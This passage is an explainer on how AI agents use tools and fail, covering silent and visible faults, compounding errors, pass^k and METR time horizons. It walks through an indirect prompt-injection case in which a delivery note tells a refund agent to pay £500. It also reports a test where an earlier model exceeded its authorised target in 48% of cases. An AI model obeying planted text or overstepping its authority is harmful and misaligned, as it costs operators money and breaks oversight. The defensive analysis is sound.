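# Tool use and the robustness of AI agents in messy and hostile conditions

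## How an AI agent uses tools and how that can fail

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result until the task ends. It acts through tools, which are pieces of software it can call to get information or change something, such as a database query, a payment service, a web browser, or control of a mouse and keyboard. Without tools, a language model can only produce text, so it cannot, for example, issue a refund.

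*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, traces this design to three systems from 2023. Toolformer was a model that learned when and how to call tools such as a calculator. ReAct alternated written reasoning with actions and observations of their results. In Reflexion, an agent that failed wrote a critique of its attempt and used it in the next one. Since then, companies have connected agents to systems that hold money and private data, and reliability and robustness have come to matter as much as raw ability. Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent does what it should, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Robustness is how well an agent's performance holds up when something goes wrong, whether by accident (a service is down, a record is stale) or because someone is attacking it.

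### One refund, step by step

For example, an online shop might have an agent that handles refund requests with three tools. One looks up an order by its number, one issues a refund for a given order and amount, and one sends an email. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked and that she wants her money back.

The harness is the software around the model that carries out tool calls, returns results and enforces limits. It first assembles the model's context, a text containing the shop's instructions (refunds within 30 days of delivery, never more than the price paid), a description of each tool (its name, purpose and arguments) and the customer's message. The model works only from this context and what it learned in training.

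The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request that names the look-up tool and gives 4417 as the order number. Nothing has happened in the shop's systems yet. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness reads the call, runs the query and adds the result to the context as text: one kettle, £38, delivered six days ago, paid by card. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which decides what to do next and writes a call to refund £38. The payment service confirms the refund, the harness adds the confirmation to the context, and the model writes a call to send an email. After the email goes out, the model writes a closing message with no tool call, and the loop ends.

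The model is given a tool's description and the results of its calls, but not the tool's code. If the description is out of date or a result is wrong, the model has nothing to check it against unless it makes another call.

A correct refund needs a correct request, correct execution, and correct use of the result, and a good score on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a set of diagnostic tasks, labels failures at these steps separately. One label is for models that never make a valid call, another is for models that make the call but leave the returned data out of their answer, and another is for models that add invented details to the returned data. For example, the refund agent might promise the money by Friday when the payment service gave no date.

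A tool call can fail even when the model's request was right. Models write tool calls in different formats. According to engineers at Red Hat, which sells software for running models, a harness that expects the wrong format may miss a call, keep only the first of several, or pass on empty arguments, with no obvious error in the logs.

This is also why an agent's closing message is poor evidence of success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. The agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the outcome is whether a single payment of £38 went to the right card.

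### Where the failures arise

Some failures start in the model's own request. Albayaydh and colleagues list error types from earlier catalogues, including invented tool names, repeated calls, and arguments with the wrong name, type or value. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), which examined a small model's mistakes, gives the example of a model that picks a text-message tool when the user asked for an email. An invented tool name is less harmful because the harness can reject it. A refund of £380 instead of £38 is worse because the number has the right type, so the payment goes through unless the tool checks the amount. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulated customer-service test with retail tools much like the shop's, includes both mistakes that the tools catch and mistakes that they don't. Its tools return an error if a payment method does not belong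 to the customer, but the airline agent has to work out for itself how many bags to charge for.

A visible fault is a tool failure that gives the agent a readable sign, such as an error message or a timeout. The agent can still respond badly. If a payment request times out, the money may or may not have moved, and a second attempt may pay the customer twice. Conventional software guards against this by attaching a key to each request so that the service can recognise a repeat. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's model writes the request afresh each time, so the retry may differ from the original and the key may no longer match.

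A silent fault looks like a normal result. For example, the look-up may return an old copy of the order, from before a colleague refunded half of it, or give the price in pence when the tool's description specifies pounds. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of the problem, argued that most tool failures come without an explicit signal, although most work on tool use assumed there would be one. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of tools for scientific research, defines a silent failure by three conditions: the call appears successful, the returned information is not sufficient for the task (for instance, because it is incomplete, altered or ambiguous), and nothing adequately discloses the limitation to the agent or the user.

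Agents are less likely to notice a fault when a tool returns a plausible wrong value instead of an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted single faults in runs of 24 multi-step tasks and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected the wrong value. The six models were small or already dated, and another language model coded the reactions (it agreed with a human coder in about 86% of cases), so the percentages may not hold for the strongest current systems. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents that ended by asserting a false answer had accepted the faulty data when they first saw it, before any retry.

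Catching a silent fault requires checking the content of the answers. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses arithmetic to do this. In the shop's case, the number of refunded orders plus the number not refunded must equal the total number of orders. If it doesn't, at least one answer is wrong, even if they all look normal.

An agent can misunderstand the user even when every tool works. If a customer asks to send a kettle back "for one that isn't broken", she wants an exchange, but the agent might call a working refund tool with valid arguments. *FAMA* (2026), a study of failures in simulated customer service, lists a nearly identical mistake. Agents can also mishandle missing information. Albayaydh and colleagues report a 2024 finding that models tended to make up a plausible value for a missing argument when they should have asked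 for it.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in more detail, by where a tool's behaviour departs from what the agent expects: outdated documentation, arguments lost on the way to the tool, crashes during execution, results in a changed format, and sources that contradict each other. These categories are useful for building tests. The division into visible and silent faults, which cuts across them, is more useful for judging an agent because it reflects what information the agent had.

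### Hostile text in a tool result

Suppose the order record has a free-text field for delivery notes, and a customer has written there that staff have approved a £500 refund and that the assistant should pay it at once. The look-up tool works correctly and returns the whole record, so the note appears in the assistant's context a few lines below the shop's own instructions.

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot, among other systems. An attacker can leave the instructions where the agent is likely to retrieve them, without ever talking to the agent.

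The attack is possible because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of text. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly written sites ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the shop's policy, the tool descriptions, the customer's message and the delivery note as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), from which it predicts the next token.

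Developers can label tool results and train models to give the operator's instructions priority over anything that looks like an instruction. Both make attacks harder, but the model still has to interpret the labels, as it interprets everything else, and nothing outside the model enforces them. David C therefore prefers an older term from computer security, the confused deputy, which means a program with privileges that acts on behalf of someone without them. The agent fits this description because it can issue refunds and the customer it acts for cannot.

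The harm a hijacked agent can do therefore depends on its tools. A refund agent that can only look up orders can give a wrong answer. If it can also issue refunds, it can lose money, and if it can send email, it can send one customer's address to another. David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Only testing can show how often planted text hijacks a given model.

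### How errors compound

The refund took three tool calls. Other tasks take dozens or hundreds, and a small error rate per step then becomes a large one for the whole task. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and nobody repairs mistakes, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step |
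|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can get before the chance of success falls to a chosen level $s$. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the limit is $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy allows a task about ten times as long.

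Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a close variant of this model roughly fitted data from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on the tasks it sets for AI agents. This variant assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one day has a 25% chance of completing one that takes two days.

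Both assumptions can fail. Errors are not always independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a deliberately dull task, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and supplied the plan. Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted errors in the earlier part of the record, so earlier mistakes were leading to later ones. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The results in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) are mixed. One model scored 22% on long tasks where the formula predicted 33%, but the average over ten models was slightly higher on very long tasks than on long ones, which no constant error rate would produce. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding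 "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems about right. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) warns, however, that a low score on long tasks may result from ordinary compounding rather than a special weakness on long tasks.

An agent that rereads an order before paying can catch its own mistake, so the assumption that nobody repairs mistakes is also too strong. Wang and colleagues looked for such chances in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and a sample of failures cannot show how often agents correct their mistakes. Still, the results suggest that much of the information needed for repair was already in the context.

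### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Because a model's output varies between runs, the refund agent may handle the cracked kettle correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, which suits a programmer who can generate ten solutions and keep whichever passes the tests. A shop needs pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because the agent gets only one attempt per customer.

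Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k along with a way to estimate it. Run a task $n$ times, count the $c$ successes, and compute

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, pass^2 comes to 36/45, or 80%. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

Because of that last averaging, two agents that both succeed 90% of the time can have different pass^8 scores. If the first has a 90% chance on every task, its pass^8 is $0.9^8$, or 43%. If the second always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, its pass^8 is 58%. Both have a pass@8 of practically 100%. The second agent is easier for a shop to use, provided someone can tell in advance which requests belong to the less reliable half and pass those to a person.

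Real scores show the same unevenness. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks in τ-bench, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2%. Consistency is only one part of reliability, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) breaks down into twelve metrics.

### What people disagree about

One dispute is whether tools make agents more robust. Looking something up lets an agent use a record instead of guessing, and check its own work, but each added tool can also break or give attackers another place to plant hostile text.

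It is also unclear whether better models will be enough to prevent these failures. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models, and models that reason before answering, carried out much longer tasks, which supports waiting for better models. Tian and colleagues tested twelve models on tools with planted but recoverable faults and concluded that scale alone does not enable models to cope with them.

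The last question is whether to defend against attackers by training the model to disregard planted instructions or by setting fixed limits, outside the model, on what the agent can do. David C argues for relying more on the limits. In the shop's case, that could be a refund tool that cannot pay out more than the order cost, whatever the model has read.

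## The case that agents need tools to be robust

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark on learning how tools behave by using them, lists three limits of a language model without tools: its knowledge is frozen, it cannot act in the world, and it is often unreliable at things as simple as adding numbers. All three matter to the refund agent. Order 4417 did not exist when the developers trained the model, so better training could not have taught it the price of the kettle. The model can write "I have refunded £38", but writing this does not move any money. If the customer had returned five items from an order with two discounts, the model might have got the total wrong where a calculator would not.

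The agent also needs feedback on whether its actions worked. If a refund request times out, the agent's context contains the same text whether or not the money moved, so even a more capable model cannot determine which happened by reasoning alone. The agent can find out by looking up the payment's status with a tool call. This is the strongest part of the argument because it holds however capable models become.

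### ReAct and Toolformer

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested an early version of the idea. It gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a few worked examples that alternated written thoughts with actions. For factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, find the next sentence on it that contained a given phrase, or submit an answer. The paper compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the same model reasoned step by step without looking anything up.

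Access to Wikipedia helped on FEVER but not on HotpotQA. On FEVER, where the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct scored 60.9% and reasoning alone scored 56.3%. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two pages, ReAct scored 27.4% and reasoning alone scored 29.4%. In 200 HotpotQA runs that the researchers read, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and 47% came from reasoning errors, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. These errors included loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action. Combining the two methods worked best. The FEVER score rose to 64.6% when the model answered from memory if at least half of its sampled answers agreed, and searched Wikipedia otherwise.

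In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of earlier systems trained for the game. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this success to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, rather than to alternating thought and action. It reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could disrupt the model's performance. This weakens the claim that alternating thought and action makes an agent robust, but it doesn't affect the simpler finding that a model invents less when it has a source to consult.

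Toolformer (2023) taught a model to use tools through training instead of prompting. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, software ran them, and the developers trained the model on the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict. On some tasks, such as arithmetic, the trained model did better than a much larger one without tools. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) points out that this work treated a tool's response as an accurate account of what had happened. That is reasonable for a calculator, but a payment service may time out after it has paid, so an agent can't safely treat the timeout as proof that the payment failed.

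### Looking facts up instead of storing them

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, put part of the argument into mathematics. They compare models that memorise facts in their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with models that query a database. A fact here is a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". Suppose that for every possible set of such facts, some setting of the parameters must recall the whole set correctly. Without tools, this requires at least

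$$P \ge \frac{N}{b}\sum_{a}\log_2 V_a$$

parameters, where $N$ is the number of names, $b$ is the number of bits per parameter and $V_a$ is the number of values that attribute $a$ can take.

The proof is a counting argument. $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each have at most $2^{bP}$ different settings, so there are at most that many different models. If there are more possible sets of facts than models, at least one set has no model that gets it right.

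In the experiments, each person had a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), which together come to about 31 bits. Houliston and colleagues cite an estimate that language models store about 2 bits per parameter in practice. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold the records of about 500 million people if it stored nothing else. Limited capacity is therefore a weak reason for a shop to connect its agent to a database. A better reason is that orders change every day, which the theorem does not cover.

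With a database, the model no longer has to grow with the number of people. The researchers construct an eight-layer transformer (the standard design for language models) that picks out the attribute from the question, writes a query, copies the name into it, and copies the returned value into the answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes. The proof assumes that questions follow fixed templates, that queries and answers fit in the model's context, and that the database always returns the correct value. It shows only that such a model exists and doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

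In small experiments, training did produce something like it. Models without a database needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact, while the number needed by models with a database levelled off at around 1,000 facts. Below that point, even the models with a database mostly memorised answers and did badly on new data. Houliston and colleagues also taught made-up facts to existing models with up to 8 billion parameters. Memorising the facts lowered scores, especially for the smaller models, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, while learning to query the database barely changed them.

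The assumption about the database matters most for robustness. The model in the proof copies whatever value it receives, so if the shop's look-up tool returns an old version of the order, the answer is out of date too. Look-ups make an agent more accurate only where the database is more accurate than the model's memory. The result also covers only one kind of tool. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Odonnat (2026) lists Python interpreters, internet access and complex agents as directions for further work.

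### Running code instead of reasoning in text

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, make a similar argument about computation. Their first theorem compares the same language model with and without a tool that always gives the same output for the same input. With the tool, the model can still write anything it could write without it, by never calling the tool, but the reverse is not true. The proof uses a function whose outputs look random and can be learned only by querying it. The tool returns the output, but a model without the tool has to guess, and its chance of guessing $m$ bits correctly is $2^{-m}$, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

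This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because Lin and Xu chose a problem that can only be answered with the tool. Still, many practical problems are like that, such as finding out whether the kettle cost £38 or £42, which an agent can't do by reasoning alone.

The second theorem is about length. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but a model that works through the same checks in prose needs at least ten million, far more than the 16,384 that Lin and Xu allowed per answer in their experiments. For any token limit, there is a problem size beyond which the model can carry out such an algorithm only by running code. The theorem compares ways of carrying out the same algorithm, so it does not rule out a shortcut, such as a formula that makes the checks unnecessary. It also assumes that the model writes the right program.

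Lin and Xu compared two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, one that could run Python and one that could not. Both had 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition math problems. On 15.4% of the problems only the version with Python ever succeeded, and on 1.8% only the version without it did. The advantage was about nine percentage points even on the problems that another language model had rated as depending mostly on abstract insight, so Python helped with more than calculation.

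Python may not explain the whole gap, because the version with Python had also gone through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while the version without it appears to have been the original model. The figures are also pass@256 scores, which are a poor guide to how reliably either version would succeed on a single attempt.

### What a check is worth

Tools can also catch mistakes the agent has already made. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its tasks right, and a test catches 80% of its wrong answers and never rejects a right one. When the test rejects an answer, the agent tries once more, again with a 90% chance of success. Out of 1,000 tasks, the agent gets 900 right at first. The test catches 80 of the 100 errors, and retrying fixes 72 of those, which brings the total to 972, or 97.2%. If a longer task consists of ten such steps, the chance of getting all of them right rises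 from 35% to 75%.

In general, the success rate is

$$p + (1-p)\,c\,r,$$

where $p$ is the success rate of the first attempt, $c$ is the share of errors that the test catches and $r$ is the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure. The example's weak point is $r$. The agent retries with the same model and nearly the same context, so it may make the same mistake again, as the model did in ReAct's loops. If some retries repeat the mistake and the rest are as good as fresh attempts, the gain shrinks in proportion.

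| Share of retries that repeat the mistake | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97.2% |
| A quarter | 95.4% |
| Half | 93.6% |
| Three quarters | 91.8% |
| All | 90.0% |

Retries can help less than expected even when the agent never gets stuck, because failures cluster on hard tasks. The uneven agent described earlier (perfect on half its tasks, 80% on the rest) also averages 90%, but it retries only hard tasks, so its final success rate is 96.4%.

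The test is useful even if every retry fails, because the shop can pass the 80 rejected answers to a person. That leaves 20 undetected errors instead of 100. But false alarms can be expensive. If the test wrongly rejects a refund that went through, the retry pays the customer a second time.

Mansoor and colleagues studied this problem in a simulation. Agents running on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite had to activate a customer's account or record an invoice while the tools sometimes timed out, showed old data or did only part of the job. One version retried after an error without checking whether the action had already taken effect. The other had a wrapper around its tools that checked first. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicated actions from 72% to 20% on the account task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the account task rose from 64%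 to 100%, although a run could evidently count as a success despite a duplicate.

Each of these figures comes from only 25 runs, and the version without the wrapper had instructions not to check, so it was easy to beat. A more informative comparison comes from the account task with a medium fault rate, where retrying without checking succeeded about 58% of the time, checking and then retrying about 72%, and checking without retrying about 80%. Mansoor and colleagues treat the two versions with checks as roughly equal and credit the improvement more to the check than to the retry.

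### Objections

Each tool an agent depends on can fail, and the risks compound across tools as they do across steps. Some faults, such as conflicting answers from two tools, arise only when an agent has several sources. Tian and colleagues tested models on tasks with faults, including such conflicts, and the best model completed 51% of these tasks.

Tools also help attackers, as with the delivery note that carried a false £500 approval. The danger depends less on how many tools an agent has than on whose text they bring in and what the shop lets them do. A calculator adds little danger because it doesn't bring in a stranger's text or pay out money.

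When the steps are known in advance, a fixed script can do better than an agent. The shop's refund policy fits in a few lines of ordinary code. The script applies the policy the same way every time and never treats a delivery note as an instruction. An agent that gets each of three calls right 99% of the time gets about 3% of refunds wrong, and the script avoids those errors.

But the script calls the same order and payment services as the agent, so the example is an argument against letting a model choose the calls unnecessarily, not against tools. The script also cannot interpret the customer's message, so someone or something else has to work out whether the customer wants an exchange or a refund. A shop could reasonably use a model for that step and a script for the payment.

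### Three meanings of "requirement"

Whether agents need tools to be robust depends on which of three claims someone is making: that an agent needs some tool to act, that robustness requires outside checks, or that more tools make an agent more robust.

An agent needs some tool to act, almost by definition, because a language model alone produces only text. One agent in a live deployment, for example, had no tool for deleting email. But being able to act doesn't make an agent robust, since an agent with a working refund tool can still refund the wrong order.

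The claim about outside checks holds, with some limits. An outside check draws on something other than the model's own output, such as the state of a database, the result of a test or a person's judgement. A check can be necessary when the context lacks the answer, as with the timed-out refund, where only new information can show whether the payment went through. But Wang and colleagues found that most of the failed runs they studied already contained evidence against the error, so a model that read its context more carefully could have caught some of those errors without another call. The agent doesn't have to do the checking itself. In the simulation by Mansoor and colleagues, the wrapper resolved the unclear cases without passing them to the model. The check must also be sound, since one that reads an old copy of the database may approve a second payment.

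The evidence does not support the claim that more tools make agents more robust. The theorem that a model with a tool can do everything it could do without one depends on the model leaving the tool alone when it should, which is not guaranteed. Using tools more often does not necessarily improve results either. When Lin and Xu trained their model to run code earlier, it went from running code an average of 1.3 times per problem to 3.3, but its accuracy on a mathematics competition did not measurably change. Tian and colleagues likewise attribute failures with faulty tools more to poor diagnosis of the faults than to how much agents used the tools.

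Some tools add no computing power even in theory. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) studies recurrent models, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory. If a tool has a finite memory and a fixed set of commands and replies, a recurrent model can do the same work internally. But a single tool with an unlimited tape to write on lets such a model carry out any computation.

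A simple instruction can also do better than an extra tool. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 could keep track of five constraints over six turns when it could see only the recent part of the conversation. GPT-5 failed without help. Tools for saving and recalling notes improved its recall, but an instruction to restate every constraint in each reply worked better. The agents with the memory tools saved some constraints up to four times in different words. They then read back at most eight notes, so a typical reading covered only four of the five constraints.

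## The view that reliability comes with more capable models

Many of the failures described so far are the model's own mistakes, such as passing a wrong argument, misreading a request or overlooking evidence of an error. One view is that these mistakes will become rare as models improve, without separate work on reliability. A more capable model makes fewer errors per step and corrects more of them, so it can carry out longer tasks.

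In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) attributed agents' ability to complete longer tasks than before mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and tool use. Companies make similar claims about particular models. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told users they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". It cited a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed the test itself, and the test covers only one kind of unreliability.

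By the compounding formula, cutting a model's error rate from 1% to 0.5% per step doubles the length of task it has an even chance of completing, from about 69 steps to 138. If the model also catches and fixes half of its remaining errors, that length rises to about 277 steps.

### How METR estimates time horizons

Most of the evidence for this view comes from METR's time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than the person.

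METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the estimates, explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and software can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on experts' estimates. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

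$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h/4^{1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when $\beta$ is 1 and a smaller fraction when the curve is shallower. METR reads both horizons off the same curve rather than measuring the 80% horizon separately.

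### How far the 80% horizon has risen

| Model | Estimate published | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | Older | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Older | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Newer | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The 80% horizon rose about sevenfold between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, but METR changed its methods between the two measurements. In January 2026, it enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). This raised the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 only from 289 minutes to 320, although it raised GPT-5's by 55%. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had generally lowered its estimates of 80% horizons. Neither change seems likely to account for a sevenfold rise.

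In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, the successors of an agent that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks will eventually succeed on them almost always.

METR published newer measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the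 designs useful.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025) proposed a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If the agent's 50% horizon is $h$, its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is $2^{-t/h}$. This equals 0.8 when $t$ is about $0.322h$, so under this model the 80% horizon should be roughly a third of the 50% horizon.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. For Opus 4.5, it predicts 93 minutes, and METR estimated 27.

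Ord's model also gives a rough timetable for reliability. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further "nine" (99.9%, 99.99%) should divide it by ten. A tenfold increase in horizons takes about two years if they double every seven months, as they did in the original data, and a little over one year if they double every four months. By this account, high reliability does come with more capable AI systems, but years after they first manage the same tasks half the time.

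In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

$S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the scale. If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if it is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Stronger models failed less often overall, but their $\kappa$ was no closer to the human value. Hamilton suggested that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while models keep failing at a higher background rate. If so, larger models would not necessarily learn to recover as people do.

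Because of this result, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But the new curve does not fully explain Opus 4.5 either. With a $\kappa$ of 0.6, which Ord took as typical, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon should be 44 minutes. The discrepancy puzzled Ord, who suggested it might be noise.

The choice of curve matters even more at higher success rates. The next table shows the horizons calculated from each curve at other success rates, using the same 50% horizon of 289 minutes for every curve.

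| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Weibull, with $\kappa$ = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| METR's curve, with the slope that gives 27 minutes at 80% | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

The data do not show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's type of curve fitted better for another seven.

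### Uneven tasks and failures on easy ones

A low 80% horizon can result from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, but half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Overall, its 50% horizon is about 118 minutes. Ord's rule would then predict an 80% horizon of 38 minutes, but the true figure is 21 minutes. Failures on the hard tasks pull the average success rate below 80% at short task lengths, while successes on the easy ones keep it near 50% over a wide range of longer lengths. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

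METR's repeated runs show uneven results. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if attempts were independent and their chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length.

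They also found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. The 27-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 falls within this range. If its real success rate on these tasks is close to 80%, a slight change in that rate could move its 80% horizon by many minutes.

This unevenness makes longer horizons weaker evidence of greater reliability. A model's horizon can rise because it has learned new kinds of task, even if it is no more consistent on the tasks it could already do some of the time.

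Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length cannot establish that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curve. Running each task more than once gives a better test. If every task has a constant failure rate, two successes in a row on one task are as likely as a single success on a task twice as long. This holds even if the rates differ between tasks, as long as the mix of rates is the same at every length. If the failure rate falls during a task, the single task that is as likely to succeed is more than twice as long, and if the rate rises, it is less than twice as long.

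Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate in METR's data. For all five leading models in the older release, the equivalent task was less than twice as long, which suggests a rising rate. The result was weaker in the newer release and disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. It also depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. Another possible explanation is that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Testing that would require running agents on the same task at several lengths.

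Part of the gap for Opus 4.5 may come from the curve METR fits to its results. METR (2026) explained in a March note on its statistical choices that the curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, although models occasionally fail them. To fit those failures, the curve becomes shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

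Fitting other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be about 0.29 of its 50% horizon, close to Ord's original prediction. The two extremes may not occur together, so this only shows that the gap could be largely an artefact of the choice of curve. However, the models did fail on short tasks, which is a problem for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised with simple work such as refunds.

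### Criticisms of the evidence

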